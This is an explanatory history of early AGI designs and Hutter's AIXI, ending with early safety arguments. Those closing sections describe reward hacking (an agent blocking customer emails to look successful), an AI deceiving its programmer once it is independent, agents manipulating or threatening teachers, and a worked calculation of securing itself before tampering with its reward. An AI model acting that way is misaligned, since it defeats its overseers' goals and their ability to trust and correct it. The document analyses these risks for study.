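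In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) treated learning as central to general intelligence. He defined intelligence as "an entity's ability to achieve goals" and general intelligence as the "essential, domain-independent skills" for acquiring a wide range of specialised knowledge, or "the ability to learn anything (in principle)". How much a system already knows does not matter by this definition, so a chess program that beats every human has no general intelligence if it cannot learn another game.

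Voss required a general system to have senses, a coherent way to store what it learns, and means of action that it can adapt. With these it had to be able to:

- store patterns that reflect real features of the world, and recognise them again
- connect patterns that are similar, different or associated
- learn actions and carry them out
- use feedback about its goals
- adjust its own settings, such as how fast it learns or how much noise it tolerates.

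It had to do all this while interacting with its surroundings, often without a teacher, and it had to handle patterns that unfold over time. It also had to choose what to look at and in how much detail, because the world supplies far more data than any system can process. Voss pointed out that when people select and format the data for a program, part of the intelligence is theirs. He planned to reach animal-level intelligence first. He expected abstract thought and language to then develop from the same abilities, without new foundations, and admitted that this view was controversial.

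Voss also kept all knowledge in a single network, but in a section he wrote with Legg, he objected to Novamente's use of logic. They argued that the symbols in a hand-written reasoning system may mean something to its designers but have no connection to the system's own experience. Goertzel and Pennachin thought it mattered less whether a system used logic than whether it learned its statements or had people type them in, and they wanted Novamente to learn them.

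### Reasoning with too little evidence and time

Wang's design assumes that knowledge and resources are scarce. In his chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin, he defined intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". He meant that the system has fixed processing power and memory, that every task is under some time pressure, and that new information can arrive at any moment and contradict what the system already believes.

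His system, NARS (short for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), therefore never treats a belief as final. It attaches two numbers to each statement. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, then

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + 1).

The 1 is a default that a designer can change. After nine white swans, the statement "swans are white" has frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. If the tenth swan is black, the frequency falls to 0.9, but the confidence rises to 0.91 because the system has more evidence in total. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief.

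NARS also calculates these numbers for its conclusions. From "ravens are birds" and "birds are animals", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, it deduces "ravens are animals" with confidence 0.81. Generalising from a single case gives a much weaker result. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", with the same numbers, it derives "birds are black" with a confidence of only about 0.45. Learning that swans are birds and are not black gives equal evidence against the claim, and NARS merges the two results into "birds are black" with frequency 0.5 and confidence 0.62. The contradiction only produces a belief with mixed evidence, whereas in standard logic it would let a system prove anything.

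To cope with limited time, NARS works in small steps. In each step it picks a concept at random, favouring important ones, and combines one task and one belief connected with that concept. When a belief helps to answer a question, the belief becomes more important and the question less important. When a storage area is full, the least important item is dropped. NARS gives the best answer it has found so far and may replace it later. It stops working on a question when other tasks displace the question, so NARS can give different answers to the same question depending on how busy it is. The smaller tasks it sets itself can become strong enough to prevent it from finishing a user's task. Wang acknowledged that the system could get out of control in this way, but he thought creative behaviour had the same source.

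Wang objected to treating intelligence as a toolbox of functions such as memory, perception and reasoning. Tools developed separately may rest on incompatible assumptions, and he expected a single mechanism to produce all these functions together. He described his aim as finding the "essence of intelligence", the kind of search Yudkowsky blamed for AI's failures. Still, both thought that researchers who studied one mental ability in isolation would misunderstand it, and Yudkowsky's levels work only as a whole.

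### Seed AI

A *seed AI* starts with a modest set of abilities and uses them to increase its own intelligence. Voss described two stages. In the first, the system acquires a large amount of knowledge using basic skills that programmers have coded. In the second, it understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

Yudkowsky explained the advantage by comparing AI design with evolution. Human ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence, so most of the brain evolved without its help. AI designers can instead begin with a crude version of every necessary part. As soon as the whole system has any intelligence, it can help build the rest.

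One obstacle is that a small random change to an ordinary program usually makes it crash, whereas a brain normally copes with small disturbances. Yudkowsky's long-term answer was to give the system a sensory modality for code. Two programs can calculate the same sequence of numbers by quite different steps, and he wanted the system to see them as the same thing, much as people see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn. One partial precedent was EURISKO, a program by Doug Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify rules of thumb. Lenat had found that the hardest part was writing the rules so that changes would sometimes improve them and not just cause errors.

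Goertzel and Pennachin saw no basic reason why Novamente could not study its own source code and make itself smarter, though they expected this to take some time. Wang was more doubtful, arguing that a system that changes its own rules of inference needs further, fixed rules for making the changes. He thought it was easy to let a program rewrite its code but hard to do it well, and he rejected the idea that more radical self-modification means more intelligence. He kept the rules of NARS fixed. None of the four reported a system that had redesigned itself, so the disagreement was about what such a system might do.

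### Three test cases

Goertzel's definition of intelligence is close to Hutter's, as he noted in a message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One difference is that the Legg–Hutter score gives the most weight to simple environments, while Goertzel's definition requires complex ones. The designs have very little in common, since AIXI is a single formula and Novamente has about two dozen cognitive processes. A possible reason, based on Goertzel's message, is that any system with finite resources will achieve some complex goals better than others, so a designer has to decide which goals matter most.

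The four blueprint writers' definitions of intelligence give different results for an exhaustive search with unlimited computing power, a giant lookup table, and a person who does well in our world but would fail in most computable worlds.

| Author of the definition | Unlimited search | Lookup table | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Intelligent | Intelligent, if the table is large enough | Intelligent |
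| Voss | Intelligent by the short definition, doubtful by the full account | Not intelligent | Intelligent |
| Wang | Not intelligent, or only in part | Not intelligent | Intelligent |
| Yudkowsky | Not by its structure, perhaps by its results | Not intelligent | Intelligent |

The unlimited search is more or less AIXI, and Goertzel and Pennachin found it odd to call a machine unintelligent if it solves any problem at least as well as any finite machine. But they thought Wang had noticed something important, which they called *efficient intelligence*, the ability to be intelligent with severely limited resources. On an imaginary IQ test for computers, a program that scores 500 using 5,000 machines ranks higher in intelligence than one that scores 100 using a single machine, but lower in efficient intelligence.

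Wang would not have minded excluding the search, because he thought an unintelligent system was often the better choice for a practical task, such as adding two numbers. Goertzel and Pennachin concluded that AIXI is "not intelligent at all" by Wang's definition, but his categories suggest a milder verdict. He called a reasoning system intelligent in certain aspects if its designers assume scarcity in some respects and not in others. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment but has unlimited resources, so it seems to belong in this middle group.

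Voss did not discuss a machine with unlimited power that searches through all programs. Such a search fits "the ability to learn anything" very well, but his full account also requires a system to be selective about what it learns, which a machine with unlimited power never needs to be. For Yudkowsky, one process repeated on an enormous scale is not a supersystem of specialised parts. But he also wrote that the quality of the resulting intelligence matters in AI, not how it is achieved. He would probably have accepted such a machine as intelligent if its results were good enough, but thought it useless as a design. His 2003 challenge to AIXItl was about its results.

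The lookup table contains a reply for every history the machine could encounter. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that intelligence is "about what, not how", so they have to accept the table as intelligent, as Legg and Hutter did, although its efficient intelligence would be very small. They may have been less comfortable with this than their definition implies, because elsewhere in the book they required a general intelligence to carry knowledge from one context to another, which a lookup table never does.

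Wang's definition excludes the table only because Wang required a system to adapt by adjusting its internal structure, which the table never does. If the table contains entries for whole histories, its replies change with experience, so from outside it seems to adapt. Voss excluded the table more directly, because he considered the mark of general intelligence to be the ability to acquire and improve knowledge rather than having it.

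Yudkowsky used a lookup table to illustrate what he thought was wrong with much of AI. He imagined researchers who do not know how a computer adds and try to type in the sum of every pair of 32-bit numbers, which would take 18 billion billion entries. A circuit that works on the individual bits does the same job with a few simple rules. Extending the circuit to 33-bit numbers takes one more stage, whereas the table has to become four times as large. Yudkowsky thought many attempts to give computers common sense resembled this table, because they stored conclusions that people work out from mental images when they need them. He admitted that the analogy did not prove this was the cause of AI's troubles.

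All four definitions count the person as intelligent, for different reasons. Goertzel and Pennachin called a system fully general at complexity N if it could achieve any goal of that complexity in any environment of that complexity. People can do this only when N is small. They handle far more complex problems in vision and social life, but the machinery they use there helps little with other problems of similar complexity, such as proving randomly generated theorems.

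Yudkowsky thought some failures of this kind were a sign of good design. Human vision works well only on the orderly images people normally encounter. If a modality for code handled every possible program equally well, he would suspect it was extracting the wrong information. The Legg–Hutter measure differs because a person's score on it would depend mainly on simple worlds unlike our own.

Voss considered human intelligence the proof that a general system can learn any specialised skill. If people cannot cope with most computable worlds, the "anything" in his definition has to mean something narrower. Wang's definition avoids this problem because it does not require success. A person who kept adapting to a strange world and kept failing there would still be intelligent. For the same reason, the definition is a poor guide to how capable a machine will be.

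### What the designers built

Yudkowsky presented a theory, not a working program. Its central component is the stored concept, which has to recognise examples, alter mental images and combine with other concepts. The system also has to be able to learn each concept with a realistic amount of computation. Yudkowsky called meeting all these requirements at once the fundamental challenge, and he did not propose a data format that would meet them.

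Wang gave the most exact description, including the formulas for the main inference rules. He had begun NARS at Peking University in 1983 and had built several prototypes. Reasoning about ordinary statements worked, but reasoning about statements that contain other statements was still in development. He focused on reasoning because it is more abstract than perception or movement, which the design covers much less.

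Voss's prototype ran on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. It could process several complex patterns a second while storing well over a million features. He planned to test the design as a security monitor, as an assistant that names objects for its user, and as an explorer of a simulated maze. The monitor would learn what a normal scene looked like, see some examples of minor disturbances and treat anything else as an emergency. Voss acknowledged that other programs had done all these things many times, but his system would be new in learning them all without task-specific programming. He kept some of the algorithms secret for commercial reasons, so nobody could rebuild or check the system from his essay.

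Novamente was the largest project. Goertzel and Pennachin described it as completely designed and partly implemented, and estimated that finishing it would take one to two years, followed by a period of teaching. The parts for basic inference, forming concepts and directing attention already existed, but those for learning procedures that achieve goals and for carrying out coordinated actions were only planned. The existing version could therefore analyse data, and customers used it on genetic and protein databases, but it lacked much of what an agent needs. A new Novamente would also have to learn from experience which kinds of reasoning to use in which situations. Goertzel and Pennachin thought the hard part would be getting the MindAgents to work well together.

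Yudkowsky's bicycle objection therefore applies to the blueprints as well, though less strongly than to AIXI. The blueprints listed the parts, but described some of the most important ones only by what they had to do. Builders could still build some of the design and find out what went wrong. In 1994 Goertzel wrote Antimagicians, a program with very little built-in structure, hoping that the structures of a mind would emerge from experience. They did not, and he gave Webmind much more structure from the start.

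## Learning against built-in design

Unlike Goertzel after Antimagicians, Hutter built almost no structure into his system. In April 2000 he wrote that AIXI would have to learn even language and image processing "from scratch". His reasons come mostly from the requirement that the agent cope with any environment.

### The argument for learning

Hutter never set out the argument in one place, but his December 2000 report contains all of its steps:

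1. A universal agent may assume only that its environment has some structure to exploit. Hutter took this to mean that the environment is computable.
2. The designers therefore cannot build in facts about one particular world, so the agent's knowledge has to come from its percepts. This includes knowledge of its task. If nobody has specified the goal beforehand, the agent has to work it out from its rewards.
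3. Bayesian inference over all programs is enough to learn any computable environment, because its predictions converge to the correct ones.
4. People who already know something useful about the environment can still pass it on, by putting it in an early percept.

Under the heading "Extra knowledge", Hutter addressed the worry that, without step 4, the agent would waste everything people already know. Let z be some background text, and let K(μ|z) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ given z as input. If the agent receives z in the first cycle, the upper bound on its total squared prediction error falls from about ln 2 · K(μ) to ln 2 · K(μ|z).

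Suppose the environment takes 10,000 bits to describe, and a text supplies all but 100 of them. The limit is 0.693 × 10,000, or about 6,931, without the text and about 69 with it. If each later percept has two possible values, the agent may miss the right probability by 0.1 about 350,000 times without the text and about 3,500 times with it.

The limit falls because every program that survives the first cycle has to print z. All the surviving programs therefore contain the bits for z, and their relative weights under Bayes' rule depend only on their additional bits. A program that already contains z needs 100 more bits to specify μ, so after the first cycle μ has a weight of roughly 2^(−100) instead of 2^(−10,000).

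Hutter said the knowledge could come in any format, provided that a short program can interpret it. The 100 bits have to cover everything the agent needs to make sense of the text, so a chemistry textbook in English is much less useful to an agent that has never seen English. Hutter suggested percepts of 2¹⁶ bits, so the first one could hold about 1,400 words, which is not much to learn a language from.

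The text could also contain ready-made algorithms, such as ones for processing images. Hutter admitted that "it would be cheating" to include them and then say that AIXI has no special-purpose algorithms. He concluded that "the boundary between implementation and training is blurred". A designer could instead build z into the reference machine, which would lower the limit on prediction error in much the same way. For a predictor, then, part of the disagreement between learning and design is only about when people supply the knowledge.

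An agent can also learn far more from percepts than from rewards alone. In his April report, Hutter compared learning from examples with learning from rewards. A parent points at things and says "this is a tree", and later points at another tree and asks what it is. Suppose the correct names for everything in the child's surroundings take 10,000 bits to describe. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so learning the names from rewards alone takes at least 10,000 cycles. If each example carries 50 useful bits, 200 examples are enough. The child then needs rewards only to learn that a question calls for an answer, which takes a small, fixed number of bits.

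Hutter thought learning chess only from the result of each game would be far too slow, and suggested showing the agent complete games first. He also advised trainers to start with easy tasks and reward about half of the agent's actions. A reward that comes half the time carries one bit of information per cycle, while one that comes once in a thousand cycles carries only about a hundredth of a bit.

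### Bayesian inference, not neural-network training

AIXI learns by starting with every program and dropping those that make a wrong prediction. It contains no neural network, though a present-day reader may take "learning" to mean training one. A neural network calculates its output with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on a set of examples, and ends with one set of weights.

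*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) draws a similar contrast with the Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A Transformer learns to represent pieces of text as numbers and uses a method called attention to combine information from the context, rather than enumerating the programs that might have produced the text.

Hutter criticised the learning methods of 2000. In his December report he wrote that reinforcement learning succeeds if the number of possible states is small, or if some method of generalising makes it small in effect. Otherwise he found existing methods ad hoc, limited to narrow domains, poor at exploring or slower to learn than necessary. In his April report he called conventional learning algorithms "unsuitable" for the general problem, partly because they could not handle environments whose rules change. He did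 suggest in passing that neural networks or genetic algorithms "may be useful" for making AIXI practical.

Yudkowsky was not enthusiastic about neural networks either. In April 2001 the writer Damien Broderick pointed him to course notes on networks that complete a pattern from a fragment. The best-known kind is the Hopfield network, whose units keep adjusting to one another until they settle into a stored pattern. Yudkowsky replied that he knew about these networks and thought they were "fine for a monolayer problem", but that they lacked the structure needed to imagine his triangular light bulb. This was a reasonable criticism of Hopfield networks. Today's image generators, which have many layers, can draw a triangular light bulb, although this doesn't show that they do it the way he described.

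A year later Yudkowsky called neural networks "generically" intelligent but not generally intelligent. He meant that, given enough computing power, people could train them on any problem where small changes lead steadily towards a solution, but that they were tools and not complete minds. He also mocked the old claim that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, writing that an earthworm's brain would have been a better comparison, though still a wrong one. His condition about computing power proved important, because the range of problems that networks can learn has grown enormously with the amount of computing.

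### What evolution built in

An agent for our world does not have to work in every computable world. Yudkowsky supported this objection with a passage by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the study of organisms to reverse engineering. They wrote that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build organisms on simple and general principles. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had picked up the opposite assumption, that the mind starts as a blank slate, from the social sciences. In his view, they had to reproduce the vast complexity that separates a human from an amoeba, nearly all of which humans share.

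One of Yudkowsky's examples was face recognition, which seems to depend on a particular area of the human brain. Evidence from patients suggested that the same area also helps people become experts at telling other similar things apart. Yudkowsky took this as a warning against simplifying the human design too eagerly, for example by leaving face recognition out of an early AI as a human peculiarity. The example also gives some support to the case for learning, since a part that looked specialised may be a fairly general learner.

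In experiments published in 2000, neuroscientists rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area developed many of the features of a normal visual area, and the animals could use it to see, though not as well as usual. The brain's outer layer can therefore learn more of its function from its input than a strict theory of built-in modules allows. However, different people use roughly the same areas for the same tasks, and many animals can walk within hours of birth.

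A defender of AIXI could reply that the knowledge built into animals also came from experience. Over billions of years, evolution kept the designs that worked, and genes pass on the results, much as a background text would. This reply preserves the claim that knowledge comes from experience only if the experience of an animal's ancestors counts. An agent that started from scratch might have to repeat a large part of their history.

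Hutter raised this objection himself. Mathematicians have defined a number, Ω, whose first n binary digits are enough to settle about 2^n questions that no general method can answer. Calculating those digits takes longer than any computable function of n. He wondered whether evolution, with its enormous computing power, had stored something like Ω in human genes. If so, a simple learning algorithm might take far too long to become intelligent. People could copy the information from their genes into the machine, but then the most important part of intelligence would be missing from the theory.

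Genes are very unlikely to contain anything like Ω itself, since evolution has had limited time and a limited number of organisms to work with. But the worry doesn't depend on Ω, because evolution may have found other useful shortcuts that are easy to store and use but would take a lot of computation to rediscover.

### Saving data and saving computation

The extra-knowledge calculation counts interactions with the environment, not the computation between them. Its impressive error limit of 69 therefore does not measure how long it takes to find a program that uses the text correctly. The missing 100 bits alone have about 10³⁰ possible values.

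Built-in structure can reduce how much experience a machine needs, how much computation, or both. Hutter's answer about early percepts addresses only the need for experience. A machine that has read a description of a good vision algorithm still needs computation to recognise it as useful among all the other things it might do.

Hutter wrote under the heading "Elegance" that many researchers believe intelligence needs a combination of many methods and much explicit knowledge. He disagreed in theory, because AIXI is simple and "seems to serve all needs", but partly agreed in practice. To reduce the computation, he wrote, designers should provide special-purpose algorithms "from the very beginning", probably many of them, to simplify the agent's inputs and outputs.

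This brings Hutter fairly close to Yudkowsky, whose design has programmers write most of the sensory modalities while the system learns its own concepts. But Hutter wanted special methods at the edges of a general learner, whereas Yudkowsky thought intelligence itself depended on the right set of specialised parts.

### A small version of AIXI that played games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) reported the first practical test of Hutter's approach, using an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. Like AIXI, the agent combined a weighted average of possible worlds with a search through possible futures, but it used approximations of both that a computer could run.

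Instead of all programs, the agent used *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, while another uses the last three bits if the latest is a 0 and only the latest if it is a 1. The number of possible trees grows quickly, from 5 that look back at most two bits to 458,330 that look back at most five, and the agent looked back between 32 and 96 bits. *Context tree weighting* calculates the exact average over all of these trees, with more weight on simpler ones. It is fast because the trees share most of their parts, so each new bit changes only one part for each bit the agent looks back.

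Instead of calculating the full expectimax, the agent sampled possible futures from its model. It sampled actions that had done well so far more often, but still tried the others occasionally. This method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, had already been successful in Go programs.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games without giving it the rules. In the Tiger game, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the indicated door is worth −6.5 points on average. If it listens again and gets the same result, the average rises to about 6.7, so listening twice is worthwhile. In the extended version, the gold is worth 30 points, but the agent starts seated. It can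 hear the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing, so it has to plan several actions ahead.

The table gives the average reward per cycle after learning. The last column is for a simpler planner that uses the same learned model and compares first moves by following each with random moves.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per move | Reward | Reward with simpler planner |
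|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

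These scores are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play paper after the opponent wins with rock and scissors the rest of the time. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and the agent then wins the next round with paper. The opponent is therefore predictable in a quarter of all rounds, which gives an average of 0.25, exactly the agent's score. Playing at random until the opponent wins with rock would average only 0.10.

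The hardest game was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever was in its direct line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues' agent learned nine games, which was good evidence for general learning at the time. But they made it practical by assuming much more than computability. Its suffix tree works well only if the recent past is enough to predict what comes next, and they said it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also chose the agent's memory length and planning horizon separately for each game.

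The agent couldn't rely on AIXI's way of exploring either, because it could look only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act randomly most of the time at first and less often as it learned. AIXI was supposed to make this kind of added rule unnecessary.

### Networks trained on random programs

More recently, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, again including Hutter, trained neural networks on the outputs of random computer programs to approximate Solomonoff induction (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). The idea follows from the definition of the universal prior as the probability that a random program's output begins with a given string. Suppose 17 out of every 18 training sequences that begin with 1111 continue with a 1. Training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The network therefore does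 best on average by giving the 1 a probability of 17/18, which is also the Bayesian answer.

After training of this kind, a predictor can learn from a new sequence without changing its weights, and its predictions improve as it reads more. Gradual weight adjustment can therefore produce a predictor that behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference, although the two processes are different.

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated the data with a tiny programming language of seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. The networks trained on about 64 million sequences. Many random programs do nothing interesting, so they changed the sampling probabilities to produce 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that such a change keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, including that every program keeps some chance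 of being sampled.

They compared five types of network in three sizes, on three kinds of data:

- On sequences from random suffix trees, context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest Transformer matched it, and so did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next.
- On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the largest Transformer was clearly the best.
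- On the outputs of random programs, larger networks did better, and longer programs were harder to predict.

Transformers trained only on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on the algorithmic tasks, so they had learned some generally useful patterns.

The match with context tree weighting is the most convincing result, because the best possible score is known exactly. The results on random programs are harder to judge. All the networks beat an estimate of how well Solomonoff induction would do at worst, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call this estimate loose because it counts only the program that produced each sequence and ignores others that would print the same thing. The Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256, whereas a predictor that had found the underlying program could keep running it. In theory, the networks approach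 Solomonoff's predictions as the limits on programs and data grow. The proof assumes that a network can represent those predictions and that training will find them, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

Later papers disagree about whether ordinary language models do something similar. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. It starts by treating a language model as a particular Turing machine, since even its random choices come from a deterministic procedure. This is correct but true of any computer program, so the paper still has to show that the model weighs explanations roughly as Solomonoff induction does.

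*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its experiments use 11,250 simple rules that each generate a string of bits. A predictor is given the first 16 bits of a string and must predict the next 64, while the search for rules expands from 4-bit descriptions to 26-bit ones. This is a clean way to study the effect of a larger search. But the paper says that its neural network is not a stand-in for a leading language model, so the experiment cannot settle what such models do.

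Others have tried to apply the theory to training itself. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), no earlier theory of universal induction led directly to a practical way of training large networks. The paper connects a Transformer's weights to Turing machine programs and uses this connection to prove limits on how well certain training objectives compress data as resources grow. In 2026, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* examined how robust learned universal predictors are, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* presented a layered version of Solomonoff's method as a machine-learning model.

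### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI has one major piece of built-in structure, the division between a model of the world and a planner that searches through it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) showed that a universal agent can work without this division. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only how much reward will follow each action, not what will happen next, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Most practical reinforcement learning also works without a world model, but all the established universal agents before AIQI had one.

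AIQI uses Bayesian inference, as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are about future reward rather than the environment. It learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards that follow, so it has to wait for those rewards. If it counts rewards over three cycles, it can score the action of cycle 10 only after cycle 12. AIQI therefore inserts completed scores into its record at regular intervals, in this case at least three cycles apart, and predicts the next score from that record.

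AIQI also takes a random action at a fixed rate. In the two-button example, an AIXI agent that looks four cycles ahead never presses R, even though R always gives a reward of 1 and L only 0.6. If AIQI acts at random once in fifty cycles, it will press R about once in a hundred cycles and eventually learn that R is better. From then on, the random actions make it press L about once in a hundred cycles, which lowers its average reward by 0.004 per cycle.

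Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come as close as desired to the best possible expected reward in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no agent without random choices, including AIXI, can get within a quarter of the best possible in every computable environment. The drawback is that AIQI will try every action sooner or later. If a third button ended all rewards for ever, AIQI would eventually press it and, like BayesExp in a trap, would still count as optimal afterwards.

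The proof also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct one about its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee avoid this circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device. AIQI is therefore not a practical design, but it shows that a general agent can, in theory, do without even a world model, which seems like a minimal requirement.

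### Large trained networks as evidence

Large language models learned to translate, write programs and answer questions without anyone writing a separate module for each task. This counts against the cognitive-architecture researchers' expectation that people would have to design much of the machinery. A general training method, with enough data and computing power, has produced more of that machinery than they thought likely.

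It supports Hutter's emphasis on learning much more than it supports his particular theory. The networks don't weigh all programs, and they are trained with the kind of methods he considered unsuitable for the general problem. They do partly resemble his theory, because both seem to favour simple explanations. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks favour simple functions even without being instructed to. Grau-Moya and colleagues cautiously suggest that language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples could be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction, though their own experiments used much smaller networks.

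The success of these models doesn't show that an agent should assume nothing but computability. Language models learn from books, code and conversations that people wrote about the world they live in. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an advantage over their own data, since random programs rarely resemble anything people want done. Much of the knowledge in those texts took people long effort to work out, and some of it is explicit algorithms. The training data are therefore like a huge version of Hutter's background text, and his remark about cheating applies to them too.

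Design still matters. The five types of network in the 2024 experiments had the same data and training, yet they differed widely in what they learned. Transformers were best at the algorithmic tasks, but LSTMs did better on longer sequences. However, the designers chose general ways to store and combine information, and did not build in any knowledge of faces, grammar or numbers.

Yudkowsky may still have been right that intelligence consists of many specialised parts. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite studies in which language models formed internal representations of a world and problem-solving procedures that nobody had programmed in. Hutter had already guessed in 2000 that anyone who examined the short programs in a working version of AIXI might find familiar AI methods inside them, or entirely new ones, but he called the idea "pure speculation".

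## Reward, goals and the first safety arguments about AIXI

AIXI has to work out even its task from its rewards, so its designers can communicate what they want only through a single number. Dai pointed out a weakness in this arrangement in his 25 April 2002 reply to Hutter.

The people who build such an agent presumably want something more useful than a large total of rewards. Their real goals are therefore encoded in the part of the environment that judges the agent's actions and hands out rewards. Dai argued that unless this evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find its weak points and collect rewards without achieving anything, and he gave drug abuse as an example. Assuming a sufficiently intelligent evaluator doesn't help, because someone would then have to build the evaluator instead.

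For example, a company might reward an agent for each complaint it resolves, using a simple program that counts a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. The agent can fix the customer's problem or block the customer's emails. Blocking is quicker and earns the same reward. If the company improves the program so that it detects blocked emails, the agent has a reason to look for something else the new version misses.

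Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and stating its goals in terms of the environment's internal state, not the agent's percepts. He thought a theory of goals needed this anyway, since people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. But he expected it to be very difficult, because AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs and there was very little theory about the internal states of such programs. A program can output the right percepts without containing anything recognisable as the object of a goal, such as a satisfied customer. Dai later recalled that Hutter had not replied.

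### AIXI as a test of safety intuitions

In 2003 Yudkowsky used AIXI in an argument with Goertzel about how to give an AI good morals. Goertzel expected developers to learn how by raising a young AI, while the AI learned from their feedback. He was far from sure that this would be enough and allowed that a systematic theory might be necessary, but he expected to find that out by experimenting with real systems.

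Yudkowsky answered that a developer without a theory cannot tell whether one is needed, because some mistakes give no warning. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality is rational self-interest and that AIs can improve only slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. While the AI depends on the programmer, cooperating serves its interests, so it seems to be learning good behaviour as expected. Once it can do without people, it no longer has a reason to cooperate, but by then it also understands deception and can tell the programmer whatever they expect to hear.

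Yudkowsky complained that nobody could pin down such a mistake in an unfinished design. When he had told Hibbard that reinforcement alone would not make an AI friendly, Hibbard replied that he had overlooked a particular learning algorithm. Hibbard (2014) later granted that his own 2001 proposal was open to corruption of its rewards. With AIXI, nobody could appeal to features yet to be added, so Yudkowsky called it "an acid test of your intuitions". He proposed that if he could show that Goertzel's training strategy would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not foreseen this, Goertzel should accept a "practice loss" and admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI beyond human level.

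Goertzel said he had not thought hard about AIXI. He argued that what he noticed about it in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what his team would notice in Novamente, their own design, which they understood much better. He added that nothing Yudkowsky had published gave even a rough probability of disaster. Yudkowsky conceded that his confidence rested on theory he had not written down.

AIXI is a useful but limited test of a training plan. If the plan fails with AIXI, intelligence alone will not make it work, and its defender has to name the feature of the real system that will. The real system may still have such a feature. In this exchange, Yudkowsky had demonstrated only that AIXItl fails when facing its own copy, which is a separate problem from reward.

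### Hutter's position and a disputed concession

Researchers call reward tampering "wireheading" after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. The rats kept pressing it, even instead of eating (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, 2014).

Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward, but he considered this a general consequence of successful AI, not specific to AIXI. He added that if there was nobody to manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward directly. He thought it would probably resist because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and he argued that most people avoid hard drugs for the same reason.

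In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot whose reward depends partly on its battery and partly on its teachers. He again expected it to manipulate or threaten the teachers. He wrote "likely no" on whether it would hack its reward, since the agent would then die and earn little, but he referred readers to a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. He left open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or psychopathic.

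Hutter's argument depends on tampering leading to an early death. If honest work earns 0.6 per cycle for 1,000 cycles, the total is 600. An agent that sets its reward to 1 and dies after 100 cycles earns only 100. But if it first spends 50 unrewarded cycles making itself safe, it can collect 1 per cycle for the remaining 950, for a total of 950. Similarly, the robot can fake a full battery reading and still recharge the real battery. The comparison with drugs is also doubtful. Muehlhauser and Hibbard suggest that most people avoid drugs because addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad. AIXI has no preferences apart from reward, so it has no such reason to avoid tampering.

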